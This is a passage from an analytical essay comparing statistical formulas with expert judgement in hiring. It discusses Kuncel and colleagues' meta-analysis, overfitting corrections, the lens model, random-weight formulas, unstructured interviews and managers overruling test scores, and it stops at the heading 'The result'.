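Kuncel and colleagues take the population figures as their main result. For job performance, these are .44 for formulas and .28 for experts, an improvement they put at more than 50 percent. An employer who hires the top fifth of applicants would gain about .62 standard deviations of performance with the formula and .39 with the experts. By Schmidt and Hunter's figures for managers' output, the difference is about 11 percent more output per manager hired.

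### Weights that fit too well

The formula has three figures for each outcome because of overfitting. Regression weights partly fit chance patterns in the sample, so a formula looks more accurate on those people than it will on the next group. The case readers' formula, for instance, correlated .62 with progress among the clients used to build it and .52 in the fresh sample. Overfitting gets worse with more predictors and fewer people. Ten predictors unrelated to performance, fitted to 35 people, will on average account for 10/34, or 29 percent, of the variation in performance, which is equivalent to a correlation of .54.

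The cleanest remedy is to try the weights on new people. When a study reported only the fit in its own sample, Kuncel and colleagues estimated the loss from R, the formula's correlation in the sample, N, the number of people, and p, the number of predictors. They began with ρ, the correlation that the best possible weights would reach in the whole population:

ρ² = 1 − (N − 3)/(N − p − 1) × (1 − R²) × (1 + 2(1 − R²)/(N − p − 2.3))

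An employer doesn't have the best possible weights, only the ones fitted to one sample. Apart from a small extra term, the correlation ω that those weights will reach with new people from the same population is

ω² = ((N − p − 3)ρ⁴ + ρ²) / ((N − 2p − 2)ρ² + p)

The highest correlation with job performance in the meta-analysis comes from a 1974 dissertation by Huck, in which a regression formula reached R = .78 among 35 women. The formula used six kinds of information: interviews, assessment-centre exercises, cognitive ability, interests, written communication and biographical data. If each kind supplied one predictor, ρ is .73 and ω is .68, but if there were twelve predictors in all, ρ is .64 and ω is .49.

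Kuncel and colleagues treat ω as the lower limit of what a formula can do and ρ as the upper limit, because an employer can keep re-estimating the weights as new results come in. With ω, the strictest correction, the formula's advantage disappeared for advancement, where formula and experts were both at .36, and for academic outcomes other than grades, where both were at .46. Its advantage for job performance shrank but remained, at .40 for the formula and .28 for the experts.

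The tie on advancement probably reflects the weakness of regression in small samples more than any strength of the experts. Four of the five advancement samples used regression, on groups of 35 to 193 people. The fifth, from Kuncel's 1999 master's thesis, had 270 people and averaged each person's scores with equal weights, so there were no fitted weights to correct. In that sample, the formula correlated .37 with advancement and the experts' judgement correlated .23. The category is also slightly inconsistent, since the sample of 193, from a study of future female military officers, has training performance as its listed outcome.

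### The samples behind the averages

Nine samples compare experts' and formulas' predictions of job performance. Two of them, both from Huck, consist of women who went through an assessment centre, where each assessor gave an overall judgement and could change it after a group discussion. Among the 91 white women, the formula correlated .62 with job performance and the assessors' judgement .41. Among the 35 Black women, the correlations were .78 and .35. These are the two widest gaps of the nine, and they come from the smallest samples and from formulas with fitted weights.

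Silzer's 1984 study of a management assessment centre found the most nearly equal results for experts and formula. For 208 people, a regression formula correlated .39 with job performance, and the ratings of clinicians who had read each person's test and exercise files correlated .37. Even if the formula had only five predictors, the corrections would lower its .39 to .36 for the population and .34 for new people. The clinicians in this sample therefore did at least as well as the formula.

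The clearest evidence for the formula comes from Feltham's (1986) *An evaluation of Home Office extended interviews for police personnel*. Feltham studied the assessment centre that chose officers and graduates for an accelerated promotion scheme in the British police, and followed some of them for up to 19 years. In a sample of 141 from this research, an equally weighted sum of exercise scores correlated .28 with job performance. The assessors' group judgement correlated .16, even though the assessors had also seen a cognitive ability score that the formula left out. Feltham concluded that the assessors relied too heavily on subjective impressions, particularly from interviews, and that the exercises could predict performance better than the final decisions did.

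For training performance the correlations were .28 and .11, and the formula used only nominations by fellow candidates and one score from a group exercise. The formulas for training and for job performance used different measures, so the outcomes may have influenced the choice of measures. If so, equal weights don't fully protect against overfitting, because choosing the predictors that happened to work in a sample also fits the formula to that sample.

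| Sample | People | Formula's weights | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huck, Black women | 35 | regression | .78 | .35 |
| Huck, white women | 91 | regression | .62 | .41 |
| Silzer, management assessment centre | 208 | regression | .39 | .37 |
| Two assessment-centre meta-analyses | counted as 131 | regression | .45 | .37 |
| British police | 141 | equal | .28 | .16 |
| Master's thesis, 1999 | 270 | equal | .31 | .20 |
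| Personal communication, 1998 | 233 (experts: 112) | equal | .35 | .26 |
| Personal communication, 1998 | 163 (experts: 48) | equal | .31 | .24 |
| Personal communication, 1998 | 120 | equal | .38 | .30 |

Weighted by the number of people, the experts' correlations in these rows average .28, as reported. The formulas' correlations average .38 before any correction, but Kuncel and colleagues report .47. The same calculation reproduces their uncorrected averages for the other four outcomes, so the .47 is probably a mistake. If it is, the .44 and .40 derived from it are also too high. Counting the assessment-centre meta-analysis behind the formula's .45 at its full size of 3,645 people would raise the formulas' average only to .43.

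The .45 comes from a 2003 meta-analysis that used regression to combine assessors' scores on separate dimensions. The .37 comes from the 1987 meta-analysis of overall ratings that Schmidt and Hunter used. The two figures are a poor comparison of formulas and experts because the meta-analyses pooled different sets of studies. Nobody knows how much of the information used for the .45 the assessors behind the .37 had.

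A safer estimate comes from the five samples in which the formula weighted every predictor equally. The formula averages .32 in those samples and the experts .22, and the formula is ahead in every one, by between .07 and .12. At those averages, hiring the top fifth would raise performance by .45 standard deviations with the formula and .31 with the experts. For managers, that difference is worth about 7 percent of average output, compared with the 11 percent implied by the published figures. The employer can calculate the formula's scores from numbers already in the file.

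The evidence for even this smaller gap is thin. Four of the five samples come from Kuncel's master's thesis and from personal communications. The list of studies does not name the predictors for the personal communications, so other researchers can't check how closely the experts' information matched the formula's. In two of these samples, the experts' correlation is based on far fewer people than the formula's. None of the individual job-performance samples is more recent than 1999. The experts who can be identified were assessors in assessment centres and similar programmes for managers, police officers and the like. Recruiters who skim résumés may do worse, and managers who know the job well may do better.

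Other studies from the same period, which are not among the 17, found no significant difference. *Mechanical vs Consensus-Derived Assessment Center Ratings* (1992) compared ratings that assessors agreed on in discussion with ratings produced by a rule, and found no significant difference in how well they predicted job performance. McEvoy and Beatty (1987), in *Unanswered Questions in Assessment Center Research*, followed about 50 managers in law enforcement for four years and found that holistic ratings were not significantly better than mechanical ones. With 50 people, chance can easily hide or create a gap of .10, so these results don't contradict the five samples. Including them in the meta-analysis would probably have narrowed its average gap, though. Kuncel and colleagues expect that any unpublished results would mostly favour the formula.

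When experts and formulas predict equally well, formulas have a practical advantage because judgement costs more. *Should Assessment Center Dimensions Be Mechanically-Derived?* (Pynes, Bernardin and colleagues, 1988) studied 110 police candidates whose assessors met to agree on ratings. Across dimensions, the agreed ratings had a median correlation of .83 with ratings that a rule produced without a meeting. Dropping the meeting would have saved the organization about $37 per candidate. When two methods agree that closely, they recommend mostly the same people, so which method is better depends on the candidates on whom they disagree. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* makes this point about medical school admissions.

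Range restriction could also account for part of the gap, and the meta-analysts had too little data to correct for it. They expect corrections to widen the difference between formulas and experts. Correcting for noise in the outcome would widen it, but if an employer had promoted people on the experts' ratings, range restriction would have lowered the experts' validity more than the formula's, as it did for the interviewer in the example with 1,000 applicants. The size of the effect depends on how closely the two sets of scores agree. Pynes and colleagues found a correlation of .71 between the mechanical ratings and the assessors' overall rating. With that overlap, two predictors that each have a validity of .35 among all applicants would differ by about .04 among the top fifth chosen by the experts. This could explain some of a gap of .10, but not most of it.

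### Experts who know more than the formula

Many of the experts in these studies had information that the formula did not use. Grove and Meehl report that this was also true in most of their 136 studies, and the formula never used more information than the experts had. An expert could beat the best possible formula only by having such extra information.

Recht explains why formulas tend to beat experts who have the same information. Suppose 100 past candidates had exactly the same scores, and 60 of them turned out to be good performers. If the future resembles the past, the most accurate forecast for the next candidate with those scores is "good", which will be right 60 percent of the time. A judge who wants to treat people as individuals might instead predict "good" for 60 percent of such candidates and "poor" for the rest. If she has only the scores to tell them apart, she will be right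 about .6 × .6 + .4 × .4 = 52 percent of the time. The same reasoning holds for every group of candidates with identical data, so the best forecast on average is always a function of past rates. Recht therefore calls the contest rigged, because scoring both sides on their average accuracy largely determines the winner.

The argument applies only to an ideal formula fitted to unlimited past data. A real formula, with weights fitted to data on 35 people or with no fitted weights at all, only approximates that ideal, and an expert could in principle come closer to it. An expert may also notice something that the formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl didn't deny that experts notice such things, but he argued that one should still count how often their exceptions turn out right.

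In the hiring studies, the experts had extra information and still usually did worse than the formulas. But the extra information makes it harder to say why. An assessor in the police study may have combined the exercise scores badly, or she may have combined them well and then let an impression from the interview outweigh them. An employer choosing between the assessors' judgement and the sum of the scores can ignore this difference, but it is the main question for someone trying to improve the assessors.

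Averages might also conceal a few experts who reliably beat the formula. Meehl looked for such experts and found little evidence of them. In one of his studies, 14 counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a formula with two predictors, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly so. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the freshman dean's office each predicted grades for the same 100 students, using letters of recommendation and the students' own statements as well as the two numbers in the formula. The formula was more accurate than two of them, and the third did not beat it by a significant margin. Even an expert who clearly beat the formula in one study might have been lucky, so Meehl wanted studies that followed the same experts over time.

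### Jobs that change and firms without data

Practitioners often object that a formula becomes outdated when the job changes, whereas an expert can adapt. Kuncel and colleagues give three replies. First, they know of no evidence that this has happened, and the main dimensions of managers' work looked much the same in 1993 as in 1951. Second, linear formulas still predict well when their weights are wrong. Dawes argued this in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), where he found that even equal weights predict better than expert judgement. A formula would lose most of its predictive power only if some predictors of good performance came to predict poor performance. Third, if a job did change that much, an expert could set new weights, which the employer would then apply by rule.

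The reply about weights is the strongest because it doesn't depend on jobs staying the same. The evidence on managers covers one occupation over four decades ending in 1993, so it can't show that the same qualities will matter in a new kind of job. If the work starts to require something nobody measured, changing the weights won't help. An expert might be the first to notice the gap, and the useful response would be to add a new measure to the formula.

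Small firms raise a different objection, that they have too few hires to estimate weights. Kuncel and colleagues answer that a firm can take weights from published research on similar jobs, or ask several people who know the job to propose weights and average their answers. Meijer and colleagues similarly leave the choice of what to measure to experts, who can draw on the research literature. People then make these judgements once, before anyone sees the candidates, and the same judgements apply to all of them.

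The five equally weighted samples support this advice, since none of those formulas needed estimated weights. The distribution company hiring one shift manager has no past data, but it can still add up three scores each for Amira, Ben and Chloe. It needs some reason to think each score predicts performance, and an unstructured chat may not deserve as much weight as the work sample.

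## Why experts fall short of a formula

An assessor who predicts less accurately than a formula using the same scores may be giving some scores the wrong weight, or she may have sensible weights but apply them inconsistently, so that a good work sample counts for more on one day than on another. She may also know something useful that is not among the scores, which would make up for part of either fault. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik published in 1952, measures each of these three effects. Kenneth Hammond used it in 1955 to study how clinical psychologists reach their judgements, and in 1964 Ledyard Tucker wrote the equation for it that researchers still use.

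### The lens model

Lens-model researchers call the scores that both the assessor and the formula can see "cues". An analyst fits two regressions to the same candidates. One predicts later performance from the cues, and the other predicts the assessor's ratings from the cues. Each regression leaves a residual, the part that no weighted sum of the cues accounts for. The assessor's validity, written rₐ, is then

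rₐ = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

Re is the validity of the best weighted sum of the cues, meaning its correlation with performance. Rs is the correlation between the assessor's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It would be 1 if she applied the same weights to every candidate and added nothing else, and it falls if her ratings also shift with, say, the previous candidate or the time of day. G is the correlation between her weighted sum and the best one, and measures how good her weights are. C is the correlation between the residuals from the two sums. It is above zero if she notices something relevant that is not among the cues, or if she correctly reads a combination of cues that a simple sum misses.

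The equation follows from regression. In standard units, performance is Re times the best weighted sum of the cues plus √(1 − Re²) times a residual, and the ratings are Rs times the assessor's own weighted sum plus √(1 − Rs²) times another residual. The correlation between performance and ratings is the average of their product, which has four terms. Two of these multiply a weighted sum by a residual, and they average zero because regression residuals are uncorrelated with every cue. The averages of the other two are the terms of the equation.

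In a hypothetical example, an assessor's candidates have scores that predict job performance with Re = .45. Her weights are good (G = .80), she is fairly consistent (Rs = .75), and she has a little knowledge beyond the scores (C = .05).

| Who or what predicts | Calculation | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor | .80 × .45 × .75 + .05 × .59 | .30 |
| A formula with the assessor's own average weights | .80 × .45 | .36 |
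| The best formula | Re | .45 |

The middle row is a model of the assessor. An analyst estimates her weights from her past ratings and applies them to every candidate in the same way. Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus model of man* (1970) proposed replacing judges with such models, a method later called bootstrapping. The model contains only what she already does on average. It predicts better than she does because removing her inconsistency adds more than the .03 her extra knowledge contributes.

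Her imperfect weights and her inconsistency lower her accuracy by about the same amount here. If she had perfect weights but stayed as inconsistent as before, she would reach .37, almost the same as the model of her. Without becoming more consistent, she would need a C of about .15 to match that model and about .30 to match the best formula.

### How good real judges are

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged the terms of the equation over 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, in fields from medicine to accounting. The 2008 version in *Psychological Bulletin* covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

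| Tasks | G | Re | Rs | C | Judge's accuracy | Lead of the model of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 259 | .81 | .79 | .80 | .05 | .55 | .09 |
| Novice judges (200) | .83 | .81 | .79 | .03 | .56 | .11 |
| Field studies (48) | .74 | .76 | .84 | .09 | .52 | .06 |
| Expert judges (27) | .68 | .74 | .83 | .17 | .49 | .01 |
| The invented assessor | .80 | .45 | .75 | .05 | .30 | .06 |

The invented assessor has roughly average weights, consistency and extra knowledge, but a lower Re. The typical task in this literature is far more predictable than job performance, partly because most of the studies were laboratory experiments with a few cues and a rule set by the experimenter.

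The expert row is less favourable to formulas than the rest. The experts' weights matched the best ones no better than other people's did, but their C of .17 made them almost as accurate as models of themselves. A given C also adds more to accuracy in hiring, because the cues leave more of job performance unexplained. Its multiplier is .37 at the average Re and Rs of the 259 tasks and .59 for the invented assessor. With a C of .17, her judgements would correlate .37 with job performance, slightly above the model of her but still well below the best formula.

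Some of that C may come from cues that the researchers did not record. C averaged .13 when judges had to find the cues themselves and .03 when the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that judges who found their own cues were using information that the investigators had left out of their models. Assessors who watch a group exercise have to find their own cues, so part of their C could come from behaviour that someone could have recorded and scored. The averages also have technical weaknesses. According to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and similar artefacts, which may have distorted their estimates of how much studies differ.

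After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but did not weight the cues better or judge more accurately overall. Practice within an experiment did improve judgement. Learning the outcome of each case added nothing to that improvement, but learning how the cues relate to the outcome helped further. Hiring managers learn even the outcomes only for the people they hire.

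*"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes evidence on consistency in hiring from a 1976 study by Roose and Doherty. Sixteen insurance agency managers judged candidates from case files with 66 cues each. Regressions fitted to each manager's judgements predicted that manager's judgements of a new set of candidates with correlations between .45 and .70. The correlation was .74 for the average of all 16 managers' judgements.

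Inconsistency also limits how far two managers can agree. If neither has any knowledge beyond the cues, the correlation between their judgements is G·Rs₁·Rs₂, where G now compares their two sets of weights. Two managers with identical weights and an Rs of .70 each would correlate only .49. They might wrongly conclude that they want different kinds of employee.

Advice to stick to their weights is hard for people to follow, because they describe those weights poorly. In another study by Roose and Doherty, professors assigned salaries to profiles of faculty members, and 40 also stated how much weight they gave each factor. For all 40, weights estimated from the professor's own decisions predicted further decisions better than the stated weights did. However, people seem to recognize their weights when they see them. Of 11 students who had rated job offers, 7 later picked out their own set of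 weights from a list of 40.

### Random weights against psychologists

If experts fall short mainly because they are inconsistent, a formula should beat them even with poor weights, as long as it applies the same weights to everyone. In 1974 Dawes and Corrigan tested this by choosing weights at random, requiring only that they be positive. On average, the random formulas matched or beat human judges in all five settings, including the prediction of grades and psychiatric diagnoses.

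The result is less strange than it sounds. Suppose k predictors are on the same scale and each pair correlates ρ, and let v be the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The randomly weighted total then correlates with the unit-weighted total by about

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + v²) + kρ))

If seven predictors correlate .40 with each other and their weights are drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and .5, the resulting scores have an expected correlation of .97 with equally weighted scores. If the predictors were unrelated, the expected correlation would still be .87. Changing the weights therefore barely changes the order of the candidates, which is why Dawes could defend equal weights in 1979.

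Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test on real hiring assessments. A management consulting firm gave them records of 847 candidates for management posts in a financial services company (A) and a food retailer (B). The firm's assessors were doctoral-level psychologists trained in managerial assessment. Each candidate took a cognitive test and a personality test, was interviewed, joined a group discussion with no appointed leader, and worked through a manager's in-tray. The assessor rated the candidate on seven dimensions (adjustment, administration, communication, interpersonal skill, judgement, leadership and motivation) and then rated their overall fit with the job. The outcome measure was a supervisor's rating of performance.

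Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with four ways of combining the seven dimension ratings. The first added them up with unit weights, and the second used regression weights fitted to the same candidates. The third drew seven random weights between 0 and .5 and applied them to every candidate. The fourth drew new random weights for each candidate, like an assessor whose priorities change from one candidate to the next. They ran each random scheme 10,000 times.

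| Correlation with supervisors' ratings | Company A, 1994–97 | Company B, 1980–88 | Company B, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates (assessors) | 231 (26) | 195 (23) | 421 (30) |
| Assessors' overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Random weights, new for every candidate: average (range) | .09 (−.01 to .19) | .16 (.05 to .27) | .12 (.05 to .20) |
| Random weights, same for every candidate: average (range) | .18 (.10 to .22) | .34 (.20 to .40) | .24 (.15 to .29) |
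| Unit weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Regression weights, on the same people | .25 | .40 | .30 |

In both samples from Company B, the worst of 10,000 formulas with constant random weights was more accurate than the psychologists. The psychologists' ratings were about as accurate as those from weights that changed with every candidate. The psychologists at Company A did better. Their accuracy of .17 was near the top of the range for changing weights, but 77 percent of the runs with constant random weights were more accurate.

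Some of the other percentages that Yu and Kuncel report do not fit their correlations. They report that changing weights never beat the assessors at Company A, although the best of those runs reached a correlation of .19. They also report that 8 percent of runs beat the assessors in the earlier sample at Company B, but the runs averaged .16, the same as the assessors, so closer to half should have beaten them. The averages and ranges are safer to rely on than these percentages.

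Correcting the regression row for overfitting, as in the 2013 meta-analysis, lowers the three figures to about .14, .33 and .25 for new candidates. At Company A, the regression then predicts performance less well than the assessors do. Unit weights need no correction, so they make the fairest comparison. Averaged over all 847 candidates, they have a validity of .24, against .15 for the assessors. This gap of .09 is close to the .10 in the five equally weighted samples from the meta-analysis. For an employer hiring the top fifth of candidates for managerial jobs, it is worth about 6 percent of average output.

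The lens model helps to explain why the assessors predicted less well than the best formula. If they had no useful knowledge beyond their dimension ratings, their validity divided by the formula's equals G × Rs, where G measures how closely their weighting matches the formula's and Rs measures how consistently they apply it. With the formula's validity corrected for overfitting, the result is about .93 at Company A and .44 and .47 in the two Company B samples. Random weights applied consistently have an Rs of 1, so the same division gives their G, which averages about .9 or more in all three samples and is about .55 in the worst runs at Company B. Poor weights alone can hardly account for the assessors' .44 and .47, so their overall ratings at Company B must have followed their own dimension ratings only loosely.

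The formulas also relied on human judgement, because they added up ratings that the same psychologists had made of the same candidates. The study therefore found a weakness in how the psychologists combined their ratings, not in what they observed. An employer that dismissed the assessors and kept only the tests would have lost the ratings that gave the unit-weighted sum its validity.

The study's design makes the case against the assessors look stronger than it is. Each assessor saw only 8 to 14 candidates on average, too few for Yu and Kuncel to estimate individual assessors' validity. Even if every assessor applied her own weights consistently, differences between assessors would count as inconsistency in the pooled data.

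The scheme with changing weights is also an odd benchmark. If ratings are standardized and correlate .40, drawing new weights for each candidate would lower validity by only about 5 percent, yet it halved validity in all three samples. Yu and Kuncel do not describe standardizing the ratings. With raw ratings, a candidate whose seven weights all happen to be large gets a high total however well he did. If ratings averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of .7, this would cut validity nearly in half. The assessors' match with this scheme thus suggests that their overall generosity was erratic, and is weaker evidence that they kept changing how much weight they gave to leadership and motivation.

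The third possible explanation is range restriction, since the companies presumably considered the overall rating when hiring and Yu and Kuncel do not correct for this. Suppose the overall rating and the unit-weighted sum each had a validity of .30 among all candidates and correlated .71, the figure from the police assessment centre. If a company hired the top fifth on the overall rating, the validities among those hired would be .15 for the overall rating and .18 for the sum. The correlation between the two would drop to .43, so the assessors would also look less consistent than they were. Selection this strict would explain all of the gap at Company A and about a third of the average gap, but little of the .17 gap in Company B's earlier sample.

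### The case for expert insight

Psychologists who assess managers argue that adding up ratings leaves out what an expert contributes. Silzer and Jeanneret (2011) gave the fullest statement of this view in *Individual Psychological Assessment*. They say an assessor forms a hypothesis about a candidate and tests it with further questions, notices patterns across separate pieces of behaviour, and judges how relevant each piece is to the job. The assessor also interprets a score against other people's scores and the candidate's own other scores at the same time, which they consider virtually impossible to do mechanically. A moderately high score for assertiveness might mean one thing in a candidate who scores high on everything and another in someone who is otherwise timid.

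In the equation, such skills would mostly raise C. An assessor may also use them when she rates the separate dimensions, and a formula that adds up her ratings then keeps the benefit. Kuncel and Highhouse (2011), in *Complex Predictions and Assessor Mystique*, disputed Silzer and Jeanneret's claims. Yu and Kuncel later gave the empirical reason, which is that lens-model studies have found very little valid knowledge outside the cues. That reason is weaker for experts than for judges in general, given the C of .17 in the 27 expert tasks, but even with that C the invented assessor would predict less accurately than the best formula. Jeanneret and Silzer replied to critics who want to remove expert judgement from individual assessments altogether, and noted that most of the commentaries supported the practice as a core skill of their profession.

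The strongest example of expert insight is noticing a rare but decisive fact, like the broken leg that keeps Meehl's cinema-goer at home. An employer might learn from a reference that a candidate for a finance job left his last employer after money went missing. No formula includes a variable for this because it happens too rarely for anyone to estimate a weight. An employer may also care more about avoiding one disastrous hire than about ranking the good candidates correctly.

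An invented example shows when acting on such facts pays. Suppose 2 candidates in 100 have a hidden fact that will make their performance two standard deviations worse than their scores imply. The formula misses it and has a validity of .45. An assessor uses the formula but lowers her forecast by two standard deviations for anyone she considers a bad risk. If she catches both real cases and flags a share q of all candidates, her validity is

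(.2025 + .08 × (1 − q)) / √(.2025 + 4q(1 − q))

If she flags only the two real cases, she reaches .53, a large improvement. If she also flags three people with nothing wrong, she falls back to .44, and with eight false alarms she falls to .37. The value of her insight therefore depends at least as much on her false alarms as on the real cases she catches.

Yu and Kuncel expect false alarms to be common. They cite research by Camerer and Johnson, which found that people see special cases too often and generalize from them too freely. A red flag also makes a compelling story, which draws attention away from ordinary information such as test scores. Their own data offer some support. The assessors may well have seen individual test results, exercise performance and biographical details beyond the seven ratings, yet they predicted less well than the sum of those ratings. But nobody recorded which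 candidates the assessors treated as exceptions, so Yu and Kuncel could not test whether those decisions were good.

### Interviews that make predictions worse

In the lens model, extra information helps only if the judge uses it well. A conversation with a candidate supplies a lot of information, much of it irrelevant, which may lead the judge to give the valid scores less weight, an effect psychologists call dilution. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2012) tested this in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* by having students predict other students' grades.

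In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. They knew the student's age, major, courses and previous grade average, and the researchers told them that previous grades were the best single predictor. Most also predicted the grades of a second student they had not met, using the same kinds of background information.

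Students' predictions correlated .61 with actual grades without an interview and .31 with one. Previous grades alone correlated .65, so students who had copied them as their predictions would have been much more accurate than the interviewers. If previous grades were the only cue and students had no other knowledge, the equation gives an Rs of about .94 for an accuracy of .61. After interviews, predictions correlated only .53 to .67 with previous grades, depending on the type of interview. This suggests that the interview moved students away from the good predictor, and that their new impressions added nothing valid to make up for it.

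In one group, the interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and after a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer by a rule instead of honestly. He said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and otherwise no. None of the interviews broke down. These interviewers rated the usefulness of what they had learned at 3.31 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.00 among those who got honest answers to the same type of question and 3.12 among those who could ask anything. Their predictions were also no less accurate, with a correlation of .42, compared with .20 and .29 in those two groups, though differences of that size could be due to chance.

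Dana and colleagues attribute this to sensemaking, the tendency to fit almost any set of answers into a coherent story. An interviewer who hears something inconsistent can revise the story or ask follow-up questions until the answers fit. Sensemaking could also explain why a judge would feel sure of a warning sign that is not there.

In a second experiment, interviews did not make predictions less accurate. Sixty-four students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them, and their predictions correlated .28 with grades, compared with .26 without an interview. The students again found random interviews as informative as honest ones. When the researchers told them that half the recordings were random, 19 of the 32 who had seen a random one still judged it honest. Across both experiments, predictions were significantly better without interviews.

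The results probably differ because of the people whose grades the students had to predict, since the first experiment had only seven grade averages and the second had eight. Previous grades correlated .65 with later ones in the first experiment and only .37 in the second, so interviews had less useful information to dilute in the second. Hiring is more like the second experiment, because no single predictor of job performance has a validity near .65. An employer with mediocre scores has less to lose from an interview than one with excellent scores. Such an employer also has less reason to expect a benefit, since interviews did not significantly improve predictions in the second experiment.

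Unstructured interviews failed to identify the better students at the University of Texas Medical School at Houston. In 1979 the Texas legislature made the school admit 50 more students, and it took them from applicants it had rejected largely because of these interviews, which had taken a lot of faculty time. Dana and colleagues report that after medical school and a further year of training, there were no meaningful differences in drop-out rates, academic or clinical performance, or honours between these students and the ones the school had preferred.

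People expect interviews to make predictions more accurate. In a third experiment, 169 students read a description of the first one and ranked the types of interview by how accurate the predictions would be. Most ranked having no interview last, and 57 percent ranked an interview with random answers above no interview. In hiring, Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid (2016) likewise argued that unstructured interview information can hurt decisions, and they linked the harm to overconfidence. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Applications of Judgment and Decision Making* (Kausel and Jackson, 2020) cites their work as evidence that people favour unstructured interviews over more structured methods. Ignorance of the research is not the whole reason, since Highhouse (2008) cites a survey in which human resources professionals were well aware of the unstructured interview's limitations.

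## When managers may overrule a test score

Yu and Kuncel had no record of which candidates their assessors had treated as special cases. When an employer gives managers a score for every applicant but lets them ignore it, the hiring records show which hires were exceptions, made against the score's recommendation. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, used such records from 15 firms to test whether managers who make more exceptions hire better workers.

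### The test and its introduction

The 15 firms all hire for the same low-skilled service job. The company that sells them the test did not allow the researchers to name the job, but it resembles data entry, call-centre work or grading standardized tests. Each worker does essentially one task, alone. The median worker stays 99 days, and one in six leaves after only a month. Every firm begins with paid training that can last from a week or two to a couple of months, so the firms care a great deal about tenure, which Hoffman and colleagues use as their main outcome measure.

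The online test takes applicants 30 to 60 minutes. It covers computer skills, personality, cognitive skills and imagined situations at work, and asks applicants to do a small part of the job. The vendor's machine-learning algorithm scores the answers by how well they predicted the behaviour of earlier workers, above all whether they quit. Managers see the score as a colour: green for high potential (48 percent of applicants), yellow for moderate potential (32 percent) and red for the lowest rating (20 percent). The managers are recruiters who generally do not supervise the people they hire. The firms encouraged them to consider the colour but let them choose whom they liked, and they hired 23 percent of green applicants, 18 percent of yellows and 8 percent of reds. Among workers who had since left, greens had stayed 122 days on average, yellows 110 and reds 92.

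The firms introduced the test location by location, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it in the same months. The records cover 127 locations, 97 of which adopted the test, and 265,648 hires, about a third of them made after adoption. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25 percent longer, after controls for location, month of hire, changes at each firm, local unemployment and each location's own trend. The estimate applies to firms that chose to buy a test, and other firms might gain less.

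An early abstract of *Discretion in Hiring* reported a gain of about 15 percent in completed tenure across 131 locations. That measure leaves out people who were still employed. In the later version, 21 percent of workers had not yet left when the data ended, and Hoffman and colleagues treat their tenure so far as a minimum. When they count only completed jobs, they still find a gain of about 14 percent.

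This part of the study compares managers working alone with managers who also have a score. Whether managers should follow the score is a separate question, and answering it requires measuring how often each manager overrules the score.

### Counting exceptions

A manager with no green applicants cannot pass over a green one, so a simple count of yellow and red hires would partly measure the applicants. Hoffman and colleagues define a pool as everyone one manager is considering at one location in one month. Within each pool,

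exception rate = (yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × greens and yellows not hired) ÷ largest number possible

A manager would make the most exceptions possible by hiring all the reds first, then the yellows, until the jobs were filled. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of three greens, which makes 3 exceptions. Hiring both reds and one yellow would have made 19, so the exception rate is 3/19, or 16 percent.

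The exception rate averaged 22 percent across the 3,698 pools. Some managers consistently made more exceptions than others, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between managers. Most paid some attention to the colours, since 86 percent of hires came from pools in which managers made fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced.

### Insight or bias

A manager might hire a yellow-rated applicant over a green-rated one because she learned something in the interview that the test missed, or because she liked him for reasons unrelated to the work. The hiring record is the same either way. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish the two by looking at how the manager's hires turn out.

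In their model, a manager hires the applicants who appeal to her most. Part of an applicant's appeal is her estimate of how good a worker he will be, based on the colour and her private impression. The rest is whatever sways her without bearing on performance, such as a shared hobby or misplaced confidence in her ability to read people. Let g be the average gap in quality between greens and yellows. Among applicants of the same colour, let s be the standard deviation of her useful insight and m that of the irrelevant part, both in units of quality. How rarely she makes exceptions then depends on

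d = g / √(s² + m²)

When d is large, the manager nearly always prefers green applicants to yellow ones. Better insight raises s and stronger bias raises m. Either change lowers d and leads her to make more exceptions, but better insight improves the quality of her hires, while stronger bias reduces it.

In an invented example, half the applicants are green and half are yellow, greens are better by half a standard deviation on average (g = .50), and each manager hires one applicant in five.

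| Manager | Insight (s) | Irrelevant liking (m) | Yellows among hires | Hires' quality above the average green applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, unbiased | .30 | 0 | 6% | .30 |
| Sharp judge, unbiased | .60 | 0 | 23% | .66 |
| Ordinary judge, biased | .30 | .50 | 22% | .09 |

The sharp judge and the biased manager hire almost the same share of yellow applicants, but the sharp judge's hires are much better. If managers differed only in insight, those who made more exceptions would have better hires. So if their hires are worse, they must be biased or mistaken, even if they also have some insight.

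### The result

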